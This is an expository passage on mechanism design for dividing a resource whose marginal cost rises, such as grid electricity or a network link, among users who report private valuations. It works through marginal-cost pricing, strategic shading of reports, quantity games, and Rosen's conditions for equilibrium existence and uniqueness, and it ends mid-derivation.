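# Allocating a shared resource with rising marginal cost when users report their own valuations

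## The planner's problem and the terms it needs

Some resources have one supplier and many users, and each further unit costs more to provide than the last. To divide such a resource well, a planner needs to know what it is worth to each user, but usually only the user knows that. Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, addresses this problem. Its practitioners write rules for collective decisions, such as auctions, votes and tariffs, assuming that all participants will do whatever serves them best. Nisan (2007), in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares this work to designing algorithms and protocols.

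Rising marginal cost makes the planner's problem harder because one user's consumption makes everyone else's more expensive. The valuation a user reports can therefore change every other user's price and share.

### A resource whose next unit costs more than the last

Electricity is the most familiar case of rising marginal cost. A grid operator generally runs the cheapest available plants first and adds more expensive ones as demand grows. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electric generator dispatch depends on system demand* (2012) lists nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants among the cheapest to run, and diesel generators and combustion turbines, which run mainly when demand is highest, among the most expensive. Operators sometimes depart from this order, for example because a plant is slow to start or a transmission line is full, but the cost of one more megawatt-hour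 still tends to rise with demand. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the price at each location in US wholesale markets reflects the cost of producing the next unit, along with line losses and congestion.

Existing customers can therefore pay more when new ones arrive, even if they have changed nothing themselves. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, also holds capacity auctions, in which power plants earn money for being available. PJM's market monitor estimated that existing and forecast data-centre load had raised capacity revenues by $29.4 billion over four auctions (Utility Dive, 2026).

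A link in a communication network has the same structure. As the total rate of traffic approaches the link's capacity, queues lengthen and data arrive late or not at all. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) model this congestion as a monetary cost that depends on the total rate through the link. The cost rises gradually, whereas a simpler model would set a hard limit on capacity.

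The same notation works for both cases. The aggregate load X is the total amount the planner allocates to all users, and C(X) is the cost of providing it. The marginal cost C′(X) is the cost of one more unit when the load is X. If marginal cost rises with the load, the cost is convex.

### What the planner wants to maximise

Let there be N users, and let user i receive xᵢ units, which are worth vᵢ(xᵢ) to that user in money. Each further unit is worth less to the user than the one before, as when a household runs the refrigerator first and the tumble dryer last. The planner's problem is then to

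maximise Σ vᵢ(xᵢ) − C(X), where X = Σ xᵢ and no xᵢ is negative.

Σ stands for the sum over all users. The planner maximises the surplus, which is the sum of the users' values minus the cost of the total load. Payments do not appear in the surplus because the planner receives whatever the users pay.

A small experiment with the allocation leads to the solution. Give user i a sliver more. The sum of values rises at the rate vᵢ′(xᵢ), which is user i's marginal value, and the cost rises at the rate C′(X), whoever the recipient is. If the marginal value is above the marginal cost, the sliver was worth giving and the planner should give more. If it is below, the planner should take some back, provided that the user has any. The planner can stop adjusting only when

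vᵢ′(xᵢ) = C′(X) for every user who receives something,

vᵢ′(0) ≤ C′(X) for every user who receives nothing.

Johari and colleagues show that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary when values are concave (marginal value falls) and the cost is convex. An optimum exists in their model because values grow at most in proportion to the allocation while the cost grows faster than the load, so beyond some point more load always adds more cost than value. The optimum is unique if every user's marginal value strictly falls.

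All served users thus have the same marginal value at the optimum, and a single price per unit can produce this allocation. The planner charges the marginal-cost price, p = C′(X), where X is the optimal load. A price taker, a user who treats the price as fixed regardless of their own actions, buys until the next unit is worth only p. Each served user's marginal value then equals marginal cost, as the optimality condition requires.

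The idea of running a network this way owes most to the mathematician Frank Kelly. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1993), in *Pricing the Internet*, had already argued that congestion would probably make usage-based pricing necessary, and proposed a "smart market" for it. According to *Design and optimization of communication networks*, a case study for the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), Kelly began to wonder whether the Internet's algorithms could serve as a distributed way of solving a large optimisation problem because of a reference in Jacobson's 1988 work on TCP, the protocol that governs how fast computers send data. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, presented algorithms in which senders adjust their rates in response to congestion signals or prices, and the rates settle at a system-wide optimum. For a single link, Johari and colleagues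 restate the result as a theorem that surplus is at its maximum if users are price takers and the price equals marginal cost. In Kelly's scheme, however, each user names a sum of money instead of describing a valuation.

### The standard example

A quadratic example keeps the numbers simple when comparing methods. User i values x units at θᵢx − x²/2, so the marginal value is θᵢ − x, which starts at θᵢ, falls by one with each unit received, and reaches zero at x = θᵢ. Supplying X units in total costs κX²/2, so the marginal cost is κX. θᵢ is the user's private information. Everybody knows κ, which sets how steeply the marginal cost rises.

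This is close to a model from the literature on electricity. *Advanced Demand Side Management for the Future Smart Grid Using Mechanism Design* (Samadi, Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues, 2012) gives each household a quadratic value of the same form and the energy provider a quadratic cost. It divides the day into several time slots and limits what a household can draw in each. The value stays flat once the household has all the power it can use, whereas in the standard example it begins to fall. This difference does not change the optimum, because at any positive price a price taker stops buying before reaching that point.

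With p for the marginal cost at the optimum, the optimality condition reads θᵢ − xᵢ = p, or

xᵢ = θᵢ − p.

Adding this up over all N users gives X = Σθ − Np. Since p = κX, it follows that

p = κ·Σθ / (1 + Nκ).

When κ = 1 and two users both have θ = 10, the price is 20/3, or about 6.67, and each user receives 3.33 units. Those units are worth 27.78 to each user, or 55.56 in total, and the load of 6.67 costs 22.22 to provide. The surplus is therefore 33.33, which is the benchmark for every other method.

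At the marginal-cost price, each user pays 22.22 and keeps a gain of 5.56. The planner collects 44.44, twice the total cost, because every unit sells at the cost of the last one and the earlier units were cheaper to provide. The planner therefore gets two thirds of the surplus in this example, which matters if the goal is to leave the surplus with the users.

The formula for p holds only if every user in the sum is served. If the second user had θ = 4, the formula would give a price of 4.67 and allocate that user −0.67 units. The planner would then leave the second user out and solve again for the first user alone, who would receive 5 units at a price of 5. This exclusion is right because the second user's first unit is worth less than 5 to them.

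### Why the planner has to ask

To compute the price of 6.67, the planner had to know that the two θs add up to 20. If the planner guessed and posted a price of 5, each user would buy 5 units. The load would be 10, the marginal cost would be twice the posted price, and the surplus would be 25 instead of 33.33.

Samadi and colleagues point out that an energy provider normally doesn't know what a household needs or how much it values electricity. Households hold this information themselves and have no reason to share it unless the rules give them one. Johari and colleagues make the same observation about the manager of a network link.

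The planner can, however, ask users for their valuations. In a direct mechanism, each user submits a report, a statement of its valuation that may or may not be true. In the standard example, a report is a number rᵢ that the user claims is θᵢ. The planner fixes in advance an allocation rule, which turns the reports into amounts, and a payment rule, which turns them into charges. A user's payoff is the true value of what it receives minus what it pays. Nisan calls a mechanism incentive compatible if no user can gain by a false report, whatever the others report.

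The revelation principle shows that asking users for their whole valuations does not limit what the planner can achieve. Suppose that some more elaborate procedure leads users to the desired allocation, with each following a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The planner can instead collect the valuations, play those strategies on the users' behalf and impose the result. A user who reports truthfully already has their best strategy played for them, so they cannot gain by lying. Nisan adds that indirect procedures are still useful in practice, since they can require much less communication.

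### What users do with the question

The payment rule matters most because without it users can gain by exaggerating their valuations. This happens if the planner computes the optimal allocation from the reports and charges nothing. Nisan considers a single item that goes free of charge to whoever claims to value it most, where everyone gains by exaggerating. In the standard example, user 1 receives (2r₁ − r₂)/3 units while both users are served. User 1's value peaks at 10 units, so that is the amount it wants when it pays nothing. If user 2 truthfully reports 10, user 1 gets 10 units by reporting 20.

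The report of 20 is user 1's best response, the choice that serves a user best given the others' choices. For any report r₂ of 10 or more, the best response is 15 + r₂/2, so a user who expects the other to exaggerate will exaggerate further. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. In this example, both users report 30 at the equilibrium, which is the solution to r = 15 + r/2.

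| Reports, with no payments | Units received | Marginal cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (both true) | 3.33 and 3.33 | 6.67 | 33.33 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 (Nash equilibrium) | 10 and 10 | 20 | −100 |

One liar is enough to wipe out the surplus. With two, the planner spends 200 to provide units worth 100.

Nash equilibrium assumes that each user can work out what the others will report, which is a strong assumption when valuations are private. The usual solution is to assume instead that users know the probabilities of different valuations. For example, suppose each θ is either 8 or 12 with equal probability, independently of the others, and each user sees only its own. A strategy then specifies a report for each θ the user might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each user's strategy maximizes its expected payoff for each of its possible valuations,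 given the other users' strategies and averaged over their valuations.

The example, still without payments, has such an equilibrium. A user's value falls off equally on either side of θ, so its best report is the one that gives it θ units on average. If the other user's report averages 30, that report is 15 + 1.5θ, which is 27 for a user with θ = 8 and 33 for a user with θ = 12. These two reports average 30, so each user's strategy is a best response to the other's. The user with θ = 8 never receives exactly 8 units, because it gets 9 if the other reports 27 and 7 if the other reports 33.

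Such an equilibrium depends on everyone having the right odds in mind, which the planner often cannot check. A dominant strategy avoids this problem because it is the best choice whatever the others do, so a user who has one doesn't need to predict their behavior. Under free allocation, users have no dominant strategy, because the best report depends on r₂. Nisan concedes that dominant strategies look too good to be true and that one should not expect them in an ordinary game. But a planner writes the rules and can sometimes write them so that a dominant strategy exists.

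### When marginal cost does not rise

Truthful reports are easy to obtain if the cost is linear. Suppose every unit costs c, so that C(X) = cX. The planner gives user i the amount max(rᵢ − c, 0) and charges c per unit. User i's payoff, θᵢx − x²/2 − cx, is highest at x = max(θᵢ − c, 0), which is the amount a truthful report obtains. This holds whatever the other users report, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The planner could equally well post the price c and let users choose their amounts, without collecting reports.

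With c = 6.67, the linear case starts from the same allocation as the standard example, with each user getting 3.33 units at a price of 6.67. Suppose both users report truthfully and user 1's θ rises from 10 to 13. Under the linear cost, user 1 now gets 6.33 units, and user 2 still gets 3.33 at the same price. Under the convex cost, the price rises to 7.67 and user 1 gets 5.33 units. User 2's allocation falls to 2.33 units, and user 2 pays 1 more per unit, even though their valuation has not changed.

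## How one report changes everyone else's best response

When user 1's θ rose from 10 to 13 under the convex cost, user 2 lost a unit and paid more for the units it kept. User 2 can change its own report in response, and the report that was best before may no longer be. This dependence of one user's best response on the others' choices is called strategic coupling. Here it occurs entirely through the aggregate load. User 1's units matter to user 2 only because they leave it with fewer or more expensive ones.

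The coupling between users is the amount by which one user's best report changes when somebody else's report rises by one unit. Its strength and direction depend on the payment rule, so a planner who changes the rule has to derive the coupling again. Under any rule, the planner writes the price and one user's allocation as functions of all the reports, substitutes both into that user's payoff, and finds the report that maximizes it. *Efficiency Loss and Uniform-Price Mechanism* (Karpowicz and Malinowski, 2008) likewise starts from the observation that when everyone's messages determine a single price, each user can anticipate its own effect on that price, and the users' decisions become interdependent.

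### How far one more unit moves the price

Price impact is the amount by which the price rises when one user obtains one more unit. It is less than C″(X), the rate at which marginal cost rises, which is 1 in the standard example. The price would rise by the full C″(X) only if the other users kept all their units. A planner who re-optimises takes some of those units back, because at the higher price the other users' last units are no longer worth what they cost.

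Suppose that user i obtains a small extra amount dxᵢ and the price rises by dp. Every other user j whom the planner still serves must end up with a marginal value equal to the new price. Its marginal value changes by |vⱼ″| per unit, so it gives up dp/|vⱼ″| units. The load therefore rises by dxᵢ minus the sum of these amounts. Since the price equals marginal cost, the load must also have risen by dp/C″. Setting the two expressions equal gives

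dp/dxᵢ = 1 / (1/C″ + Σ 1/|vⱼ″|), with the sum over all users j other than i.

In the standard example, C″ and |v″| are both 1, so the price impact is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. This matches what happened when user 1's θ rose. User 1 gained 2 units, user 2 gave up 1, and the price rose by 1.

The other users reduce user 1's price impact by taking fewer units as the price rises, and they reduce it more when their marginal values fall slowly. If user 2's marginal value fell by 4 per unit instead of 1, user 2 would give up fewer units and user 1's price impact would be 0.8. If it fell by only 0.25 per unit, the impact would be 0.2. With N users like those in the example, the impact is 1/N.

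*Endogenous Market Power* (Weretka, 2005) derives price impact in the same way for a whole economy. When one trader departs from its equilibrium quantity, the price moves until the other traders are willing to absorb the difference. But these traders know that they move the price too, so they change their quantities less in response to a given price change. The formula above covers the special case in which the others are price takers. In the general case, each |vⱼ″| becomes |vⱼ″| plus trader j's own price impact. One trader's price impact therefore raises everyone else's, an effect Weretka calls mutual reinforcement. If both users in the standard example take their price impact m into account, and the planner still charges marginal cost, then m = 1/(1 + 1/(1 + m)), which gives m ≈ 0.62, compared with 1/2 when the other user is a price taker.

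The formula holds only for small changes, and its sum leaves out users whose allocation is already zero, because they have nothing to give up. The marginal cost may also have kinks, as Johari and colleagues allow in their model of a network link. At a kink, C″ has one value for an increase in load and another for a decrease, so obtaining a unit changes the price by a different amount than giving one up.

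Users who submit reports do not choose their quantities directly, so one more piece of arithmetic is needed. The planner treats the reports as if they were true and computes the price p = a·Σr, where a = κ/(1 + Nκ), which is 1/3 in the standard example. User i then receives rᵢ − p units. With R for the sum of the others' reports, this is

xᵢ = (1 − a)rᵢ − aR.

Raising a report by 1 therefore raises the price by 1/3 and the user's own allocation by 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/2, which is again the price impact.

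### Reports with no payment

A user who pays nothing wants exactly θᵢ units. Setting xᵢ = θᵢ and solving for the report gives the best response

rᵢ = (θᵢ + aR)/(1 − a).

With two users, the best report is 15 + R/2, as calculated earlier, so each extra unit in the other user's report, R, raises it by half a unit. If both users start by reporting truthfully and then each keep choosing the best response to the other's last report, their reports climb from 10 to 20, 25 and 27.5, halving the remaining distance to 30 each time. The surplus falls from 33.33 to 0, −41.67 and −68.75, approaching −100.

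The planner gives each user its report minus the computed marginal cost, so the best response for a user who wants θ units is to report θ plus that marginal cost. At the equilibrium, the marginal cost is 20 and the report is 30. When user 1 exaggerates, the computed marginal cost rises, and user 2 has to exaggerate more to receive the same amount.

Users exaggerate more when there are more of them. When all N users have the same θ, each reports θ(1 + Nκ) in equilibrium. Ten users with θ = 10 and κ = 1 would each report 110 and receive 10 units. The planner would spend 5,000 on units worth 500 to the users.

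### Reports with a marginal-cost price

If the planner charges the price it computes from the reports, users no longer gain by exaggerating, because they must buy the extra units they ask for. But they can gain by reporting slightly less than their true valuation, θ. A user who does this gives up a few units that were barely worth their price and pays less for all the units it still buys.

User i's payoff is θᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − p·xᵢ. One more unit brings the user its marginal value and costs it the price, plus the rise in price on everything it buys. At the best report these balance:

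θᵢ − xᵢ = p + (price impact)·xᵢ.

Since the planner sets xᵢ + p equal to rᵢ, the condition becomes

rᵢ = θᵢ − (price impact)·xᵢ.

The user shades its report by its price impact times the amount it buys. Writing xᵢ in terms of the reports gives the best response

rᵢ = [θᵢ + a²R/(1 − a)]/(1 + a),

which is 7.5 + R/8 with two users and θ = 10. If user 2 reports 10 truthfully, user 1 does best to report 8.75. The price falls from 6.67 to 6.25, and user 1's gain rises from 5.56 to 6.25. User 2, who has done nothing, gains even more. It gets the same lower price on a larger amount, and its gain rises from 5.56 to 7.03.

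At the equilibrium, both users report 8.57. The price is 5.71, each user receives 2.86 units, and the surplus is 32.65, which is 2% below the optimum. The planner's revenue minus its cost falls much more, from 22.22 to 16.33, and most of the difference goes to the users. In this example, shading mainly transfers money from the planner to the users and wastes little surplus.

The waste is larger when users differ, because those who buy more have more reason to shade. In the earlier case, each θ is 8 or 12 with equal probability. Because payoffs are quadratic, a user needs to know only the average of the other's report, which can replace R. A user with θ = 8 then reports 7.07, shading by about 0.93, and a user with θ = 12 reports 10.07, shading by about 1.93. When two such users meet, the high-value user ends up with a marginal value of 7.64 and the low-value user with 6.64, while at the optimum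 both would be 6.67. The planner therefore allocates too little in total and gives the high-value user too small a share of it.

An observer cannot tell from the reports alone whether users are shading. Two users with θ = 10 who shade to 8.57 submit the same reports as two honest users with θ = 8.57. Weretka proves more generally that any equilibrium with price impact has the same prices and trades as an equilibrium of price takers with different preferences. An outside observer who sees only prices, trades and initial holdings cannot tell the two equilibria apart.

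Electricity generators can face the same strategic problem as sellers. *Intercept Function and Quantity Bidding in Two-stage Electricity Market* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a format in which each generator submits a supply schedule with a fixed slope and chooses only the intercept, much as a user in the standard example chooses only r. In the real-time stage of this market, total demand does not respond to the price, so only rival generators adjust when one generator changes its output. A generator's price impact is therefore one divided by the product of the slope and the number of rivals. Price-anticipating generators, unlike price takers, allow for the effect of their own bids. They produce what a planner would choose if each generator's cost included an extra term equal to half its price impact times the square of its output. With a single generator, there are no rivals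 to adjust, so the price impact is infinite and this equilibrium does not exist.

### Quantities instead of reports

The planner could also ask each user to order a quantity instead of reporting a valuation, then supply all the orders and charge everyone the marginal cost of the total for each unit. Economists call this game Cournot competition, though the players are usually sellers choosing their outputs. Karpowicz and Malinowski analyse the version with buyers.

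Price impact is larger here. When user 1 orders one more unit, user 2's order stands, so the load rises by a full unit and the price by κ. Nobody gives way within the game. Writing Q for the total of the others' orders, user i's payoff is θᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − κ(xᵢ + Q)xᵢ, and the best response is

xᵢ = (θᵢ − κQ)/(1 + 2κ).

In the standard example, a user's best response is (10 − Q)/3. At the equilibrium, each user orders 2.5 units, the price is 5, and the surplus is 31.25.

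As under priced reports, each user balances marginal value against price and price impact. If two identical users both have price impact m, each receives 10/(3 + m) units. Price takers, for whom m is 0, receive 3.33 units each. Users who submit reports have m = 1/2 and receive 2.86, and users who order quantities have m = 1 and receive 2.5. The outcomes of the two priced games differ only because m differs.

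| Rule | Best response | Units each | Marginal cost | Gain per user | Planner's revenue minus cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost price, true reports | – | 3.33 | 6.67 | 5.56 | 22.22 | 33.33 |
| Reports, no payment | 15 + R/2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | −200 | −100 |
| Reports, marginal-cost price | 7.5 + R/8 | 2.86 | 5.71 | 8.16 | 16.33 | 32.65 |
| Quantities, marginal-cost price | (10 − Q)/3 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.38 | 12.50 | 31.25 |

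Among the rules with a price, users do best where the surplus is lowest. Karpowicz and Malinowski find the same conflict when they compare ordering quantities with a scheme in which each user states the total it is willing to pay. Under their assumptions about the price function, users prefer to order quantities, but the manager should ask for payments because the resulting surplus is at least as high. They note that the manager, by choosing the rules, also chooses which variable users can manipulate.

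### Why reports rise and quantities fall

In both games with reports, a user's best report rises when the others report more, so economists call the reports strategic complements. In the quantity game, a user's best order falls when the others order more, which makes the orders strategic substitutes. The users want the same resource and face the same cost in each game. Their responses differ because of what a report commits a user to, not because they are rivals in one game and imitators in the other.

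A report of r is a schedule under which the planner supplies r − p units at price p, so each price increase of 1 automatically reduces the user's quantity by one unit. An order for a fixed quantity is also a schedule, but its quantity stays the same when the price rises. The user then has to correct for a schedule that reduces its quantity by too much or too little.

When allocation is free, a user wants θ units whatever the marginal cost. If the others report more and the computed marginal cost rises by 1, the schedule gives the user one unit less, so the user raises its report by 1 to get the unit back.

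With a price, the user does want to cut back, but by less than the schedule does. Its best quantity is (θ − p)/(1 + m), which falls by 2/3 when m = 1/2 and the price rises by 1. The schedule cuts the allocation by a whole unit, so the user raises its report by 1/3 to recover the difference. This correction is small, which is why the coupling is only 1/8. The user still ends up with less when another user reports more. If user 2 raises its report by 1, user 1's best report rises by 1/8 and its allocation falls by 1/4.

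In the quantity game, m is 1 and the best quantity falls by half a unit when the price rises by 1. The user has to make this reduction because the order does not fall automatically. With more users, these reductions can add up and overshoot, so repeated best responses may not converge.

If one schedule takes away too much and the other too little, some schedule in between should take away the right amount. *Competition in supply functions and conjectural variations* (Menezes and Quiggin, 2023) finds such a schedule for two sellers. Each seller offers α + βp units at price p, where the rules fix the slope β and the seller chooses only α. With β = 0, the game is Cournot competition. A larger β makes the rival more responsive to price, which reduces a seller's own effect on the price. At one value of β, a seller's best α is the same whatever the rival chooses, so each seller has a dominant strategy.

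Their result also holds in the standard example, which has buyers instead of sellers. Suppose that a report of r entitles a user to r − sp units, where the planner sets s. At s = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, each user's best report is 6.18 whatever the other user reports, provided that the planner serves both. Each receives 2.76 units, and the surplus is 32.36, which is between the surpluses in the two priced games. Users no longer need to predict each other's reports, but they still buy too little because they still affect the price.

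The planner must also be able to impose the slope. In Klemperer and Meyer's *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (1989), firms that do not know what demand will be choose an entire supply function instead of a single price or quantity. Menezes and Quiggin show that, with linear demand and linear marginal cost, Klemperer and Meyer's equilibrium has the slope at which the best α stops depending on the rival. But when users choose their own slopes, each user's best slope depends on the others' slopes. If user 2's schedule is rigid, user 1's price impact is 1 and its best slope is 1/2. If user 2's schedule has a slope of 1, user 1's price impact falls to 1/2 and its best slope rises to 2/3.

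Slopes are therefore strategic complements. Bizzarri (2026) proves this in *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* for firms that buy from and sell to one another along supply chains. The equilibrium is also ex post, meaning that the slopes remain best responses after the firms learn the intercepts of the schedules, which may be random. A firm's best response still depends on how sharply the others respond to the price, but the firm does not need to guess how high their demand will be, so it needs to know much less about them.

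### Checking whether there is any coupling

Before looking for an equilibrium, a planner should check whether users have any reason to consider each other's reports. The planner can do this by changing R in the best response and seeing whether the best report changes. It stays the same in three common cases, but only one of them guarantees truthful reports.

In the simplest case, cost is linear, so C″ is zero and so is the price impact. This is why truthful reporting was a dominant strategy at a price of c per unit. If users pay nothing, they still overreport. The planner deducts c from every report, so a user who wants θ units reports θ + c. With θ = 10 and c = 6.67, the user reports 16.67 whatever the others do.

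A marginal cost that rises only slightly comes close to this case. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the price impact between two users from 0.5 to about 0.09 and, with priced reports, reduces the coupling from 0.125 to about 0.007. Weretka concludes more generally that industries with nearly constant marginal cost are fairly competitive even with few firms. A planner with few users may therefore want to measure the slope of the marginal cost first.

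Coupling also disappears when the cost is separable, meaning that the total is the sum of costs that each depend on only one user's allocation. If each of the two users has its own generator with a cost of xᵢ²/2, marginal cost still rises, but only with that user's own consumption. The planner gives a user who reports r an allocation of r/2. If it charges that generator's marginal cost for every unit, the user's dominant strategy is to underreport its value as 6.67, because a higher report still raises its own price. If the planner charges the actual cost of xᵢ²/2 instead, the user's payoff equals the surplus from serving it, and the best report is the true value, 10.

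*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models a pricing problem with this structure, in which a single seller runs a large language model for many buyers. Each buyer privately knows how much it is willing to pay, how many tasks it has and how much it minds waiting. The hardware processes tasks in batches. Larger batches are cheaper per task up to a point, but slower, because tasks in the same batch compete for memory bandwidth. Fast service therefore costs more, and the marginal cost of faster service grows without bound near the limit of the hardware.

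In this model, one buyer's report does not change another's best response, although the setting looks like a textbook case of a congested resource. A batch cannot be larger than one buyer's number of tasks, so a buyer's tasks compete only with each other. Serving a buyer with s tasks and total quality Q costs s·c(Q/s), where c is the convex cost of one task, and this cost does not depend on other buyers' tasks. The seller posts a menu of qualities and prices based on the distribution of buyers, not on any particular buyer's report. Each buyer therefore picks the same item whatever the other buyers choose.

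Without coupling, McDougall and Sankaralingam can focus instead on how to sort buyers by impatience. They show that impatient buyers voluntarily choose faster hardware if upgrading improves quality more for them than for patient buyers. This condition held in 87 of the 105 configurations they tested, with Nvidia's H100 chips as the economy tier and its B200 chips as the premium one. In one set of calculations, where hardware costs were a large share of a request's value, offering both tiers raised profit by 26% to 66% over the better single tier at all but the tightest time limit. At that limit, 10 seconds, two tiers earned about 20% less.

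The separability is an assumption about how the seller runs its machines. If a server batched several buyers' requests, each additional request would slow the others, and the cost would again depend on a shared load. A shared queue or a limit on total capacity would have a similar effect. McDougall and Sankaralingam include neither, but they suggest random demand as an extension that would connect their model to congestion between buyers. Their result that a buyer gains nothing from a false report therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to a shared, congested server.

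Finally, the planner can keep the shared convex cost and choose a payment rule, such as externality payments, that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Each user's best report is then its true valuation θ, regardless of R. The allocations still depend on each other, so user 2 loses units when user 1's θ rises, but user 2 cannot gain by changing its report.

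## Checking that an equilibrium exists and is unique

Most of the equilibria so far came from setting two identical users' choices equal and solving. This method assumes that an equilibrium exists, and it misses any in which identical users choose differently. A planner who relies on a predicted load or price needs to check that the equilibrium exists and is unique.

Take the quantity game, but let the users differ. With κ = 1, θ₁ = 6 and θ₂ = 10, the best responses are

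x₁ = (6 − x₂)/3 and x₂ = (10 − x₁)/3.

Each formula gives one user's best order for a given order by the other. An equilibrium is a pair of orders that satisfies both formulas, which here is 1 unit for user 1 and 3 for user 2. If the users ignored each other, they would order 2 and 3.33 units. That pair is not an equilibrium, because user 1 wants only 0.89 units when user 2 orders 3.33, and user 2 wants 2.67 when user 1 orders 2.

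With N users there are N such conditions. Given any list of N orders, one per user, we can form a new list by replacing each order with that user's best response to the others. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, meaning a list that the replacement leaves unchanged.

If there are several fixed points, the planner also has to know which one the users will reach. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2015) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who says it is not clear how players would single out one equilibrium from the set, or why they should play it at all.

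### Rosen's existence theorem

The standard existence result comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. A game is concave if

- each user's possible choices form a closed, bounded and convex set,
- payoffs are continuous in everyone's choices, and
- each user's payoff is concave in its own choice when the others' choices are fixed.

Every concave game has at least one equilibrium.

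The proof turns the N conditions into one, in a construction that *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) sets out. Let s be the list of current choices and t a list of alternatives. Add up what each user would get by switching alone to its choice in t while everyone else stays at s:

ρ(s, t) = Σ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is user i's payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for the others' current choices. If each user's options are separate from the others', tᵢ affects only user i's term. The list t that maximises the sum therefore contains a best response for every user. Concavity makes the set of maximising lists convex, continuity keeps that set from changing abruptly as s changes, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees some s that is a best response to itself.

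In the quantity game, the choices form a convex set because the resource is divisible, so a user who can order 1 unit or 3 can also order 2. The choices are bounded because nobody orders more than θᵢ units, since beyond that point the value falls and the payment keeps rising.

Reports have no natural upper limit, which can prevent an equilibrium from existing. Suppose the planner gives away a fixed supply of 6 units, dividing it so that reported marginal values are equal wherever possible. A user then gets all 6 units by reporting at least 6 more than the other. Two users with θ = 10 each want to do this, but they can't both succeed, so there is no equilibrium. If the planner caps reports at 20, both report 20 and receive 3 units each.

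Continuity holds if the marginal cost has no jumps. Concavity requires more than a convex cost. The second derivative of a user's payoff with respect to its own order is

−|vᵢ″| − 2C″(X) − xᵢC‴(X).

Falling marginal value and rising marginal cost make the first two terms negative. C‴, the rate at which the slope of the marginal cost changes, is zero in the standard example. If marginal cost climbs steeply and then levels off, C‴ is negative, and the last term can outweigh the others. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) rules this out by assuming that the users' total bill, here X·C′(X), is convex.

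An electricity supplier with one cheap plant and one expensive plant can violate that assumption. Let marginal cost be 1 for the first four units, climb almost vertically to 6, and stay there. Two users with θ = 10 can then order 2 units each at a price of 1, for a gain of 16 each. A user who orders more pushes the price to 6 and can gain at most 8, so this is an equilibrium. Ordering 4 units each at a price of 6 is also an equilibrium, with a gain of 8 each. Neither user can bring the price down by ordering less, because the other's 4 units already use up the cheap supply.

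The users prefer the low-price equilibrium, where the surplus is 32, but the planner prefers the other one, where it is about 36. A user's payoff is not concave because it has two peaks. When the other user orders 2 units, the payoff rises to 16 at an order of 2, falls while marginal cost climbs steeply, and rises again to 8 at an order of 4.

### Rosen's uniqueness condition

Even when every payoff is concave, there may be several equilibria. Rosen's condition for uniqueness concerns how all the users' marginal payoffs change together. Write gᵢ(x) for the rate at which user i's payoff rises with its own choice. The condition, called diagonal strict concavity, requires positive weights wᵢ such that, for any two different lists x and y,

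Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) < 0.

This condition rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose x and y are two different equilibria. At x, user i does not gain by moving towards yᵢ, so (xᵢ − yᵢ)gᵢ(x) ≥ 0. At y, user i does not gain by moving towards xᵢ, so (xᵢ − yᵢ)gᵢ(y) ≤ 0. Every term in the sum is then at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

In the quantity game, gᵢ = θᵢ − xᵢ − κX − κxᵢ. Let dᵢ be the difference xᵢ − yᵢ and D the sum of these differences. With equal weights, the left side of the condition is

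−Σdᵢ² − κΣdᵢ² − κD².

The first term comes from falling marginal value, the second from each user's own effect on the price, and the third from the price they share. The total is negative whenever x and y differ, so the equilibrium is unique for any number of users and any valuations. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) uses the same method for a different game. It checks the condition with equal weights and cites Rosen for the rest of the argument.

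A unique equilibrium can still be bad. The game with free allocation also passes the test as long as both users receive something, but its equilibrium has a surplus of −100.

The quantity game has only one equilibrium even under a much weaker definition, coarse correlated equilibrium. Under this definition, users' choices may be random and may depend on a common signal, and no user would gain by committing to one fixed choice before seeing the signal. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that each game in a class that includes linear Cournot competition has only one such equilibrium. The quantity game belongs to this class, so letting users coordinate on a signal adds no new outcomes.

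The test was easy here because payoffs are quadratic, so marginal payoffs are linear. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) covers games whose payoffs are general polynomials. Once a payoff has degree three or more in a player's own choices, deciding whether the game is concave is NP-hard, and so is checking the version of Rosen's inequality that allows zero. A fast method for all such games is therefore unlikely. The paper instead gives a sequence of increasingly powerful tests, each of which runs in polynomial time. For almost all games that have the property being tested, some test in the sequence confirms it.

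Rosen's existence theorem also covers constraints that users share, such as a hard limit on the load, but these can allow more than one equilibrium. With θ = (6, 10) and a limit of 3 units, any split that gives user 1 between 0 and 1.5 units and user 2 the rest is an equilibrium, because both users would like more but neither can get it unless the other orders less. The planner can remove this ambiguity by adding a surcharge of 2 per unit to the marginal-cost price. The users then order 0.5 and 2.5 units, which add up to the limit.

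### One equation in place of N

The quantity game has a feature that makes Rosen's machinery unnecessary. The other users affect user i only through the load X, so its choice can be written as a function of X alone. At a positive order, marginal value equals price plus price impact times the amount bought:

θᵢ − xᵢ = κX + κxᵢ.

Since an order cannot be negative, this gives

xᵢ = max(0, (θᵢ − κX)/(1 + κ)).

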